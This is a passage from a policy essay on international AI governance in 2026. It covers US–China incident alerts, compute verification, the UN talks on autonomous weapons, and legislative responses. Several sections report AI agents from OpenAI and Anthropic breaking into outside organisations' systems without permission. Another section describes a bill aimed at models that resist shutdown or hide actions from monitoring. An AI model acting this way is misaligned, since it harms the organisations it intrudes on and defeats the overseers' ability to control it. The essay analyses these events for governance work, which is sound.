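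Third, each government must be able to get the facts from its own companies. An American official can't report an incident to Beijing within 24 hours if the developer hasn't told the government, and no federal law specifically requires the developer to do so. The White House accord with leading AI companies may help a little. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments are voluntary, and CNA mentions no duty to pass the auditor's findings to the government.

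China's regulators can demand more from companies, but the country's generative AI rules exempt models that a developer does not offer to the Chinese public. Both governments also divide responsibility for AI among agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither has an institutional structure that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. This is a problem for an alert system, because a Treasury official who received a warning about a runaway model would need to know right away which engineers to contact and whether he had the power to order a company to shut it down.

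### Checking what computers are doing

Verification researchers mostly focus on large training runs, because these need thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could compare manufacturers' sales records with the chips in declared data centres, and look for undeclared data centres by their electricity use, cooling equipment and heat. This should work well for the largest sites, which can use as much power as a city.

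Smaller sites are harder to find. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 14 megawatts, less than many factories use. A government with smuggled or domestically made chips that never appeared in a foreign company's records could hide such a site in an industrial district. By the time the computation finished, though, the best models elsewhere would probably have used far more.

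Inspectors would also have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes one method. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model's weights during training, and the developer would log the data and steps it used. An inspector could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether each led from one saved record to the next. The inspector would repeat only a small part of the work, but a developer that falsified its log would risk being caught at any point.

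Other proposals depend less on the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. The main advantage of having several is redundancy. If two approaches each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, just enough to make compliance worthwhile in the first example. But a security service that controlled the building, the network and the staff might defeat both at once.

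Baker and colleagues also caution that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies. Training is also becoming harder to identify, because developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and learn from the results, and much of that computation looks like serving customers. More efficient methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so a fixed cap on computation becomes less effective over time. Inspectors could also steal secrets, a problem that also arose in 1946.

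At present, a rule about very large, declared data centres would probably be easier to verify than a worldwide limit on dangerous capabilities. A duty to report incidents needs the least technology to verify, because many serious incidents leave victims and traces outside the company, but an incident that stayed inside a developer's network might never be discovered.

### Four views of a deal

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks that every month of the American lead counts. If he is right, whether a deal is worth having depends on trust and verification. He estimates the lead at six to nine months, so if American developers slowed down and Chinese ones secretly carried on for that long, the whole lead would be gone. This is a strong argument against training limits that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against a duty to report incidents, which would not slow anyone down.

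Trump objects mainly to rules made by a large group of countries. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Before the September summit, he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). After Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of trillions of dollars in value (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*, republished from *The Epoch Times*).

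Trump's remarks are more consistent than they sound. A government whose companies lead in AI has reason to fear a body in which countries without frontier developers could outvote it, and a pact with its only close rival does not carry that risk. However, he moved from leaving AI alone to supporting joint guardrails in about two months, and he could reverse that position as quickly.

Bessent tries to keep cooperation and competition separate. He told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against Chinese models. He blamed those models for every AI-based attack. But AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations that summer, so an alert system would also have to report American failures.

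Xi has been more consistent. He called for human control of AI in September and November and wants the two countries to coordinate. His government has also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). As the follower, China can easily recommend coordination, since it may restrain the United States more. Beijing has not publicly offered the harder concession of letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

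China also wants relief from chip controls, but the September talks excluded them. The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted before the September talks that they would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" because Washington would not compromise on access to technology. So far he has been roughly right. If the United States refuses to ease chip controls in exchange for Chinese limits on AI, it has to find a limit that China would accept for its own safety alone.

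The analyst Paul Triolo, cited in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation, theft of models and use by non-state groups. Brookings considers that too ambitious for the next phase. It recommends regular contact between technical experts from the main agencies, without trading concessions. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues asked in 2025 which kinds of safety research rivals could share without handing over dangerous capabilities, and found verification methods and common protocols among the more suitable.

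The Brookings plan is the easiest to carry out, and experts who know each other would make any later alert more credible. But because it avoids bargaining, it can't by itself produce a binding limit. Joint work on verification is more likely to lead to one, since neither government will accept a limit until it trusts the method for checking compliance.

### The hotline of 1963

The Washington–Moscow hotline shows how much two rivals can agree on without restricting themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to transmit, translate and deliver, and Khrushchev broadcast some of his over the radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link, which began working on 30 August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones so that leaders would have a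 written text and time to think.

The hotline did not limit any weapons, but its memorandum was much more precise than anything published about the AI channel. An annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link through Tangier, and the equipment each side would supply. Each government had to keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. About ten weeks after the September 2026 summit, the public still did not know who would answer an AI alert.

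The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a duty to warn each other in the Accidents Agreement of September 1971, eight years after they set up the hotline. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. A binding rule on AI incidents would look similar. The two countries had already used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when each wanted to be sure that the other did not misread its naval movements.

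American and Chinese leaders have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008, but these links are of little use if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An alert about a runaway AI model could also go unanswered, especially if the government receiving it suspected that the model was a deliberate attack.

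## The United Nations and the talks on autonomous weapons

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave the other 191 members of the United Nations without a say. All 193 can vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations, which states may lawfully ignore. A binding rule would require a treaty or a decision by the Security Council, whose fifteen members can bind every state. The Council used this power in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all countries to pass laws against helping terrorists get weapons of mass destruction. It could do the same for AI in a single meeting, but the United States and China can each veto such a decision, so the two would have to agree first.

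### A scientific panel and an annual dialogue

The UN has created two bodies for AI, and neither can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research for governments without recommending particular policies. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In its first report, which took three months, the panel warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with growing AI capabilities.

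The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every government and to companies, researchers and campaign groups. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The next is due in New York in May 2027.

The Geneva meeting ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The governments did not agree on what it should require. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base it on human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, the governments agreed more about access to the technology.

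Written submissions before the meeting showed a similar preference. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments apparently want the UN to help them use AI, which China's new AI organisation also offers to do.

The panel may matter more in the long run, because negotiators need some agreement on the facts. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a framework treaty two years later, though it set no binding limits on emissions. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was frank about the next step. Agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", she said, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

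### A forum where one objection is enough

Autonomous weapons are the only AI subject on which a UN forum has negotiated detailed wording for a possible treaty. The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in separate protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each of its 128 parties chooses which protocols to accept.

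The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a proposal. If each of the 128 parties had a 1 percent chance of objecting and decided independently, a proposal would pass 28 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 128). Governments don't decide independently, but having so many parties makes consensus hard even when nearly all of them are willing.

A state may have reason to veto a protocol it could decline to join, because a new protocol can also affect states that don't join. Their allies may refuse to take part in operations that use the banned weapon, and lawyers may cite the text when they argue about what older law already requires.

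Consensus has sometimes worked. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later accepted the ban, and none of them thought they were giving up much.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for more than a decade. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The group met for ten days a year and worked by consensus. It adopted its report in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the report a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

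A few days later, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the report to the meeting that prepared the November conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an unofficial machine transcript of his remarks. The report defines lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the law of armed conflict applies to them and requires "control and human judgment" so that their users comply with that law. It also lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

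*Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's characteristics beforehand. This would include a drone that an officer sends to destroy any tank within ten square kilometres, but not a drone whose pilot chooses each target by video. The definition may change in the final text.

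Several governments said the search for consensus had weakened the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said the final version had dropped references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had included. The United States praised the report and asked for several more years of expert work. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how its own forces keep control.

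Singapore warned against a premature treaty, saying it would "hardly be considered effective" without the states most able to build these weapons. That is a fair point about effectiveness, but if everyone waits for those states, they can block any treaty.

### How four powers voted in New York

The General Assembly votes by majority, so a few states cannot block its resolutions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and its second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The second resolution set up informal consultations instead of treaty talks because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed a negotiating mandate.

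The table uses two UN meeting records, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The first record covers the vote in the table's first row, which the Assembly's disarmament committee held before the Assembly adopted its 2023 resolution. The records list the states that voted against and, for the first two rows, those that abstained.

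| Subject and date | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | For or absent | Against | Abstained | Against |
| AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
| AI in nuclear command systems, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Against | Not against | Not against |

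Russia opposed all three resolutions. The United States voted against the last two, which is more striking because the nuclear resolution demanded human control of nuclear command systems, a principle similar to one President Biden had affirmed with Xi in Lima a year earlier. The United States evidently found it easier to make the promise to one rival than to accept it as a demand from the Assembly, though the resolution also covered more than the Lima statement.

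Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among 40 countries that had called for new law, but notes that it wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons. A ban on use alone would leave China free to develop and stockpile them. India helped block treaty talks in 2021. In September 2026 it supported further discussion but opposed parallel talks elsewhere, and it did not want any framework to restrict legitimate research or peaceful uses.

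In October 2026, 163 states, a large majority, backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention's consensus rule still applied when its parties met in Geneva the following month.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), a statement from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. By March 2026, In den Bosch was saying that governments would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported.

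At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, the last good chance to start negotiations that year, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so. After a week of talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

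About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on *The Guardian*, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, and China as supporting a new protocol or being open to one.

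It is hard to know how firm these positions are. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument, but it may want a non-binding one. China can express openness at little risk while Russia and the United States prevent a vote. The 2028 deadline will test both positions only if the expert group produces a clearly binding draft.

### Why the text would barely affect frontier models

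A defence ministry might buy a general-purpose model and use it to summarise intelligence, suggest targets that an officer approves one by one, and guide drones that choose their own targets after launch. Under the December draft, only the drones would be lethal autonomous weapons. Suggesting a thousand targets a day to a tired officer might be just as dangerous, but it would fall outside the definition because a human would still intervene before each strike.

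Even for the drones, the duties would fall on the state that uses them. The ministry might ask the developer for more testing before signing a contract, but the developer could still train any model it liked and sell it to everyone else. A model that helped a criminal make a pathogen or break into a bank would be outside the definition, because it isn't a weapon system that selects and engages targets. The definition also covers some weapons without advanced AI, such as a missile that homes in on radar signals.

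The UN's work on AI therefore leaves a gap in binding rules for frontier models. The weapons talks could produce binding law, but only on weapons, and the Global Dialogue, which covers civilian AI, cannot bind anyone. According to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026), Guterres said at the opening in July that the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield.

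### Two treaties that bypassed the strongest states

States that want a stricter rule don't have to wait for consensus in the convention. Panama pointed to Article 8, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. States can also negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as campaigners have urged since at least 2021. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, and in 2017 a majority of the General Assembly produced a ban on nuclear weapons in spite of every state that had them.

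The landmine treaty grew out of a failure under this convention, whose parties agreed in May 1996 on only modest limits on anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The treaty entered into force in March 1999. Axworthy fits Young's description of an entrepreneurial leader, since he represented a middle power and succeeded by choosing the procedure and the deadline.

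The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine treaty, but its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, most former producers stopped making them, and the legal trade almost disappeared. The United States limited its use of mines for long periods, although its policy changed more than once. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, willing states reached an agreement and then put pressure on the rest, an approach that largely worked for landmines. But Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

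The treaty banning nuclear weapons was negotiated just as quickly. The General Assembly called for negotiations in December 2016, and 122 states voted for the finished text the following July. It took effect in January 2021. No NATO member or nuclear-armed state has joined, and the treaty has not led any of the nine nuclear-armed states to dismantle a warhead.

The difference is mainly in who had the weapon and how much they valued it. Dozens of countries had made landmines, and many could give them up because they were cheap and had substitutes. Enough of these countries joined that the others looked isolated. Only nine countries had nuclear weapons, and all nine regarded them as essential to their security. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, because two states host nearly all the developers and both see AI as central to their economic and military power.

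Unlike missile forces, AI developers have customers. A company that sells models to foreign hospitals and banks may care about its reputation in those countries, so condemnation from states such as Austria or Mexico could matter more to it than to a nuclear force. A treaty that the developers' host states don't join could therefore have somewhat more effect on frontier AI than the nuclear ban has had on warheads.

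### What members could do to a developer outside the treaty

If 90 countries signed a treaty banning models that can carry out major cyberattacks unaided, and the United States stayed out, the treaty would not bind the United States. Its members could not stop a developer in California from training such a model, inspect the developer's data centres, or fine it for conduct that took place entirely in America. American users could legally continue to use the model.

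The members would still control their territory, companies and citizens. They could bar the model from their markets, refuse to host its data centres, forbid their pension funds to invest in the developer and prosecute their nationals who worked on the model. If the developer had annual revenue of $50 billion and earned a tenth of it in those countries, it would risk losing $5 billion a year, more than three times the largest fine that the EU could impose on it under the AI Act. The developer might still decide that a more capable model was worth the loss.

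An AI treaty would have the most leverage if the countries that supply AI hardware joined it. The landmine treaty forbids its members from helping anyone do what it prohibits, and an AI treaty could copy that clause. If the Netherlands and South Korea joined, the clause could stop ASML from selling lithography machines, and SK Hynix from selling memory, for chips that would train a banned model. But the governments most likely to sign are those that supply the least of what AI developers need. The Netherlands and South Korea both depend on American protection or technology, and South Korea opposed binding rules even on autonomous weapons.

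### The campaign for red lines

Campaigners want international limits on AI itself, whoever uses it. Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it at the launch. The signatories ask governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement, on things AI must never do. The organisers' examples include uses, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, and capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy or improve itself without human approval.

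A second appeal, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for much more. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported its development. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement.

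Supporters of red lines argue that governments can agree on a few extreme dangers even when they disagree about most other things, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on atmospheric nuclear tests. Critics reply that nobody has a reliable test for many dangerous capabilities, so a developer could cross a line without knowing it or deny having crossed it. Both may be right, since governments could ban AI control of nuclear launches now but would need much better evaluations to enforce a ban on AI self-improvement. Neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding list of red lines by early December 2026, so the first campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

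*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Duncan Snidal and colleagues, had already described why those two governments matter so much. It sets out four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus, one would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one would widen access to AI, and one would bring researchers together to work on safety. The UN panel now does some of the first body's work, and a body of that kind can be useful even if a host state ignores it.

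For the second body, by contrast, the paper treats persuading states to take part as one of the main difficulties. Certifying that Chile and Kenya met every standard would not make anyone much safer, because neither country trains frontier models. If either the United States or China stayed out, its developers could continue as before, and the other government would have a reason to stay out too. A forum open to all states can produce the first treaty text, but only the US and Chinese governments can apply it directly to the companies that train the most advanced models.

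## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 produced binding rules

After a serious accident, the United States and China might accept rules they would otherwise refuse. Scholars who study critical junctures expect shocks to have this effect, and there were several in 2026. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, repeatedly got into other organisations' computer systems without permission.

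In June, an OpenAI prototype entered a closed section of an Australian government portal for health statistics. cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* reports that it could read non-public files and write data to an internal server, but apparently took no personal information. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI agents. Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten of its own test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. No deaths are known to have resulted from these incidents.

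OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. It did not tell the Australian government about the June breach until September, when it emailed a general inbox that officials check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

### Government responses up to December 2026

The table lists the main responses in the United States (including California), the EU, Australia, Britain and China. A measure counts as already under way if the government or legislature had begun work on it before 21 July.

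| Date in 2026 | Government | Response | Binding? | Caused by the incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | United Kingdom | AI Security Institute publishes an account of its own test incidents | No | Yes |
| July | China | Rules for human-like AI services take effect | Yes | Already under way |
| 15 July | Australia | Plan for national AI standards | No | Already under way |
| 23 July | United States | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | No, a bill | Yes |
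| July | United States | FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | No, a bill | Unclear |
| 2 August | European Union | Commission begins enforcing the rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Already under way |
| 9 September | California | Two laws on AI auditors | Yes, with later starting dates | Already under way |
| 25 September | United States and China | Agreement to set up an incident channel | No | Unclear |
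| 29 September | United States | White House Accord with six companies | No | Unclear |
| Early November | European Union | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | No new rule, but an existing legal power | Yes |
| 6 November | China | Ratification of the WAICO agreement | Yes, but apparently with no duties for developers | Already under way |
| 10 November | Australia | Promise of mandatory safeguards and a regulator | Not yet | Partly |
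| 16 November | United States | Licences for chips that serve Chinese firms remotely | Yes | Already under way |
| 1 December | European Union | Ministers call for a global safety agreement | No | Unclear |

All five binding measures were under way before OpenAI's disclosure. The American chip rule cites cyberattacks among its reasons, but the House had already voted in January to close the same gap. The incidents led to bills, questions and promises.

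The EU had legal authority for its questions because it had passed the AI Act two years earlier. Britain had no comparable law. Its institute tests models but does not regulate the companies that make them.

### How a breach changed Australia's plans

Australia came closest to making a new rule in response to an incident. The government had announced national AI standards in July, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, before it knew about the breach. The Prime Minister of Australia's later *Meeting of National Cabinet* set a target of early 2027 for national laws and focused on the energy, water and land that data centres need. On 25 September, after OpenAI's email, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the laws might also require companies to report breaches.

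By 10 November the plan had grown considerably. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Frontier companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach and went further on one, which had asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting.

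The breach probably influenced the contents of the planned law more than the decision to legislate. This fits the idea that a shock favours whoever already has authority and a draft. There is no law yet. According to cash.ch, the government expects to introduce the bill in early 2027 and has not said when the duties would start.

Australia will join the EU in imposing a binding evaluation duty on developers if the duty survives. Australia's market is much smaller than Europe's, so a developer could leave it more easily. However, OpenAI is helping to build a huge data centre near Sydney, which gives the company a reason to stay on good terms with the government.

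### Bills in Congress

American legislators reacted within two days. On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and models that took over $100 million of computing power to develop. According to Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model after certain incidents. These include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, or pursuing an unintended goal outside controlled testing.

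The company could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. A company that ignored an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day, or $600 million over 30 days. California's current maximum is $1 million per violation. The act would cover a host state, and the first shutdown order would constrain a developer more directly than anything in the state laws.

Even bills that appeared within days of an incident are hard to attribute to it. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It came out in the same week as the Kill Switch Act, but its six sponsors from both parties had probably been discussing it for longer. Henrys, in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, notes that before OpenAI disclosed anything, Senator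 Mark Warner had already called for compulsory testing by the National Security Agency. By September, senators from both parties were negotiating another safety bill. According to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, people close to the talks said the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

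None of these bills had become law by early December. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in mid-September the House had one working week left before its election break. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed, and President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Krishnan reports that a Senate hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on what to do next. Senator Josh Hawley argued there that developers should be liable for the harm their agents cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says this position put him at odds with much of his own party and the White House.

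### What made the Chernobyl convention so quick

The best-known treaty to follow quickly from an accident concerns nuclear safety. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce it until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October. An AI treaty on the same timetable would be ready by 21 December 2026, but governments have not publicly begun to negotiate one.

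By the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had existed for 29 years, employed technical experts and counted both superpowers as members, so states already had a place to negotiate. AI has no such body. The UN's scientific panel summarises research, and WAICO does not include the United States. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither has announced that it is open.

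Negotiators in 1986 also had a text to work from, the guidelines the IAEA had published in January 1985 on which nuclear events states should report and what information they should share. Experts met in Vienna on 21 July and drafted the notification convention and a second one on emergency assistance in less than four weeks. AI negotiators could draw on the reporting duties in the EU, California and New York, but these would need a good deal of reconciling. A 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that the EU and California use different categories of harm. It also found no duty to report near misses, which might be the most useful thing for governments to share.

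The third advantage was that the notification convention required very little. If an accident may send dangerous radioactive material across a border, the state where it happens must promptly tell the countries at risk. That state does not have to change its reactors, admit inspectors or pay compensation. The convention needed only three states to bring it into force, so it took effect before the Soviet Union ratified it that December.

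An AI treaty could be just as narrow. A duty to warn another country when an agent breaks into its computers would have covered the June breach in Australia if OpenAI had told Washington about it.

Rules for the reactors themselves took far longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it entered into force in 1996, ten years after the Chernobyl accident. Even then, it set out general principles and relied on states to review one another's reports. If an AI crisis follows the same pattern, a duty to warn might come within months, but limits on how developers train or release models would take years.

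### Chatham House's case for a crisis

Four months before the Hugging Face breach, Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, set out conditions for a crisis to produce international rules. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that better summits cannot solve the main problem, which is that the United States has no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and China cannot let outsiders examine its models' weights. A crisis could change both positions, because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and makes inaction look worse than cooperation. Governments would still need institutions to act through, since crises rarely create these from nothing.

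The paper compares three earlier crises:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 froze credit in every major economy at once. Central banks and the G20 already had the means to respond, and a stricter bank capital standard, Basel III, followed.
- WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers for ransom, hit more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in 2017. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.
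- Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Governments blamed one another, the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and the pandemic left little durable machinery for the next one.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers equally. Trusted experts and existing ways to coordinate also help. The incidents of 2026 clearly met only the condition about experts, since cybersecurity has plenty of them. Thubron reports that some sceptics blamed the Hugging Face breach on careless engineering or dismissed it as publicity. The agents in the best-known cases came from American companies, so China could treat the problem as an American one. No international body had authority over AI incidents. The incidents led to much activity inside countries but no binding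 international rule, which is roughly what the paper's findings would have led us to expect.

That is a respectable result for an argument published in advance, but three cases cannot show which of the four conditions matters most. Chernobyl also casts doubt on one of them, equal harm. The fallout landed mostly on the Soviet Union and the rest of Europe and barely affected the United States, yet the convention took only five months. Equal harm may matter less when the rule requires so little of countries.

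### Whether five months without a death is a fair test

A defender of the crisis theory can reply that 2026 had no real crisis, since nobody died and no economy stopped, and that few legislatures can pass a major law in five months.

The lack of deaths explains the absence of binding rules better than the lack of time does. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, the UN Security Council took 17 days to require every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism, which the great powers already agreed they wanted. By contrast, when Mexico ran out of money to service its debts in 1982, the US Congress took fifteen months to pass a law on bank capital. Covid-19 shows that even millions of deaths may not be enough if governments disagree about the cause.

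But the theory can never be proved wrong if its defenders can dismiss every incident as too small, so a deadline would help. Congress took fifteen months to act after the Mexican default, and fifteen months from July 2026 is October 2027. If Australia has a reporting duty in force by then, the theory will have some support outside the host states. If Congress has still passed nothing and no other AI disaster has happened, the theory will look much weaker for incidents of this size. A deadly incident before then would be a harder test of the theory.

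Governments can prepare without knowing which result to expect. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, and cite the 2016 agreement in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years when enough governments wanted it. A short treaty on AI incidents would take less work to draft than most, and governments could use the summer of 2026 to decide which events it should cover.
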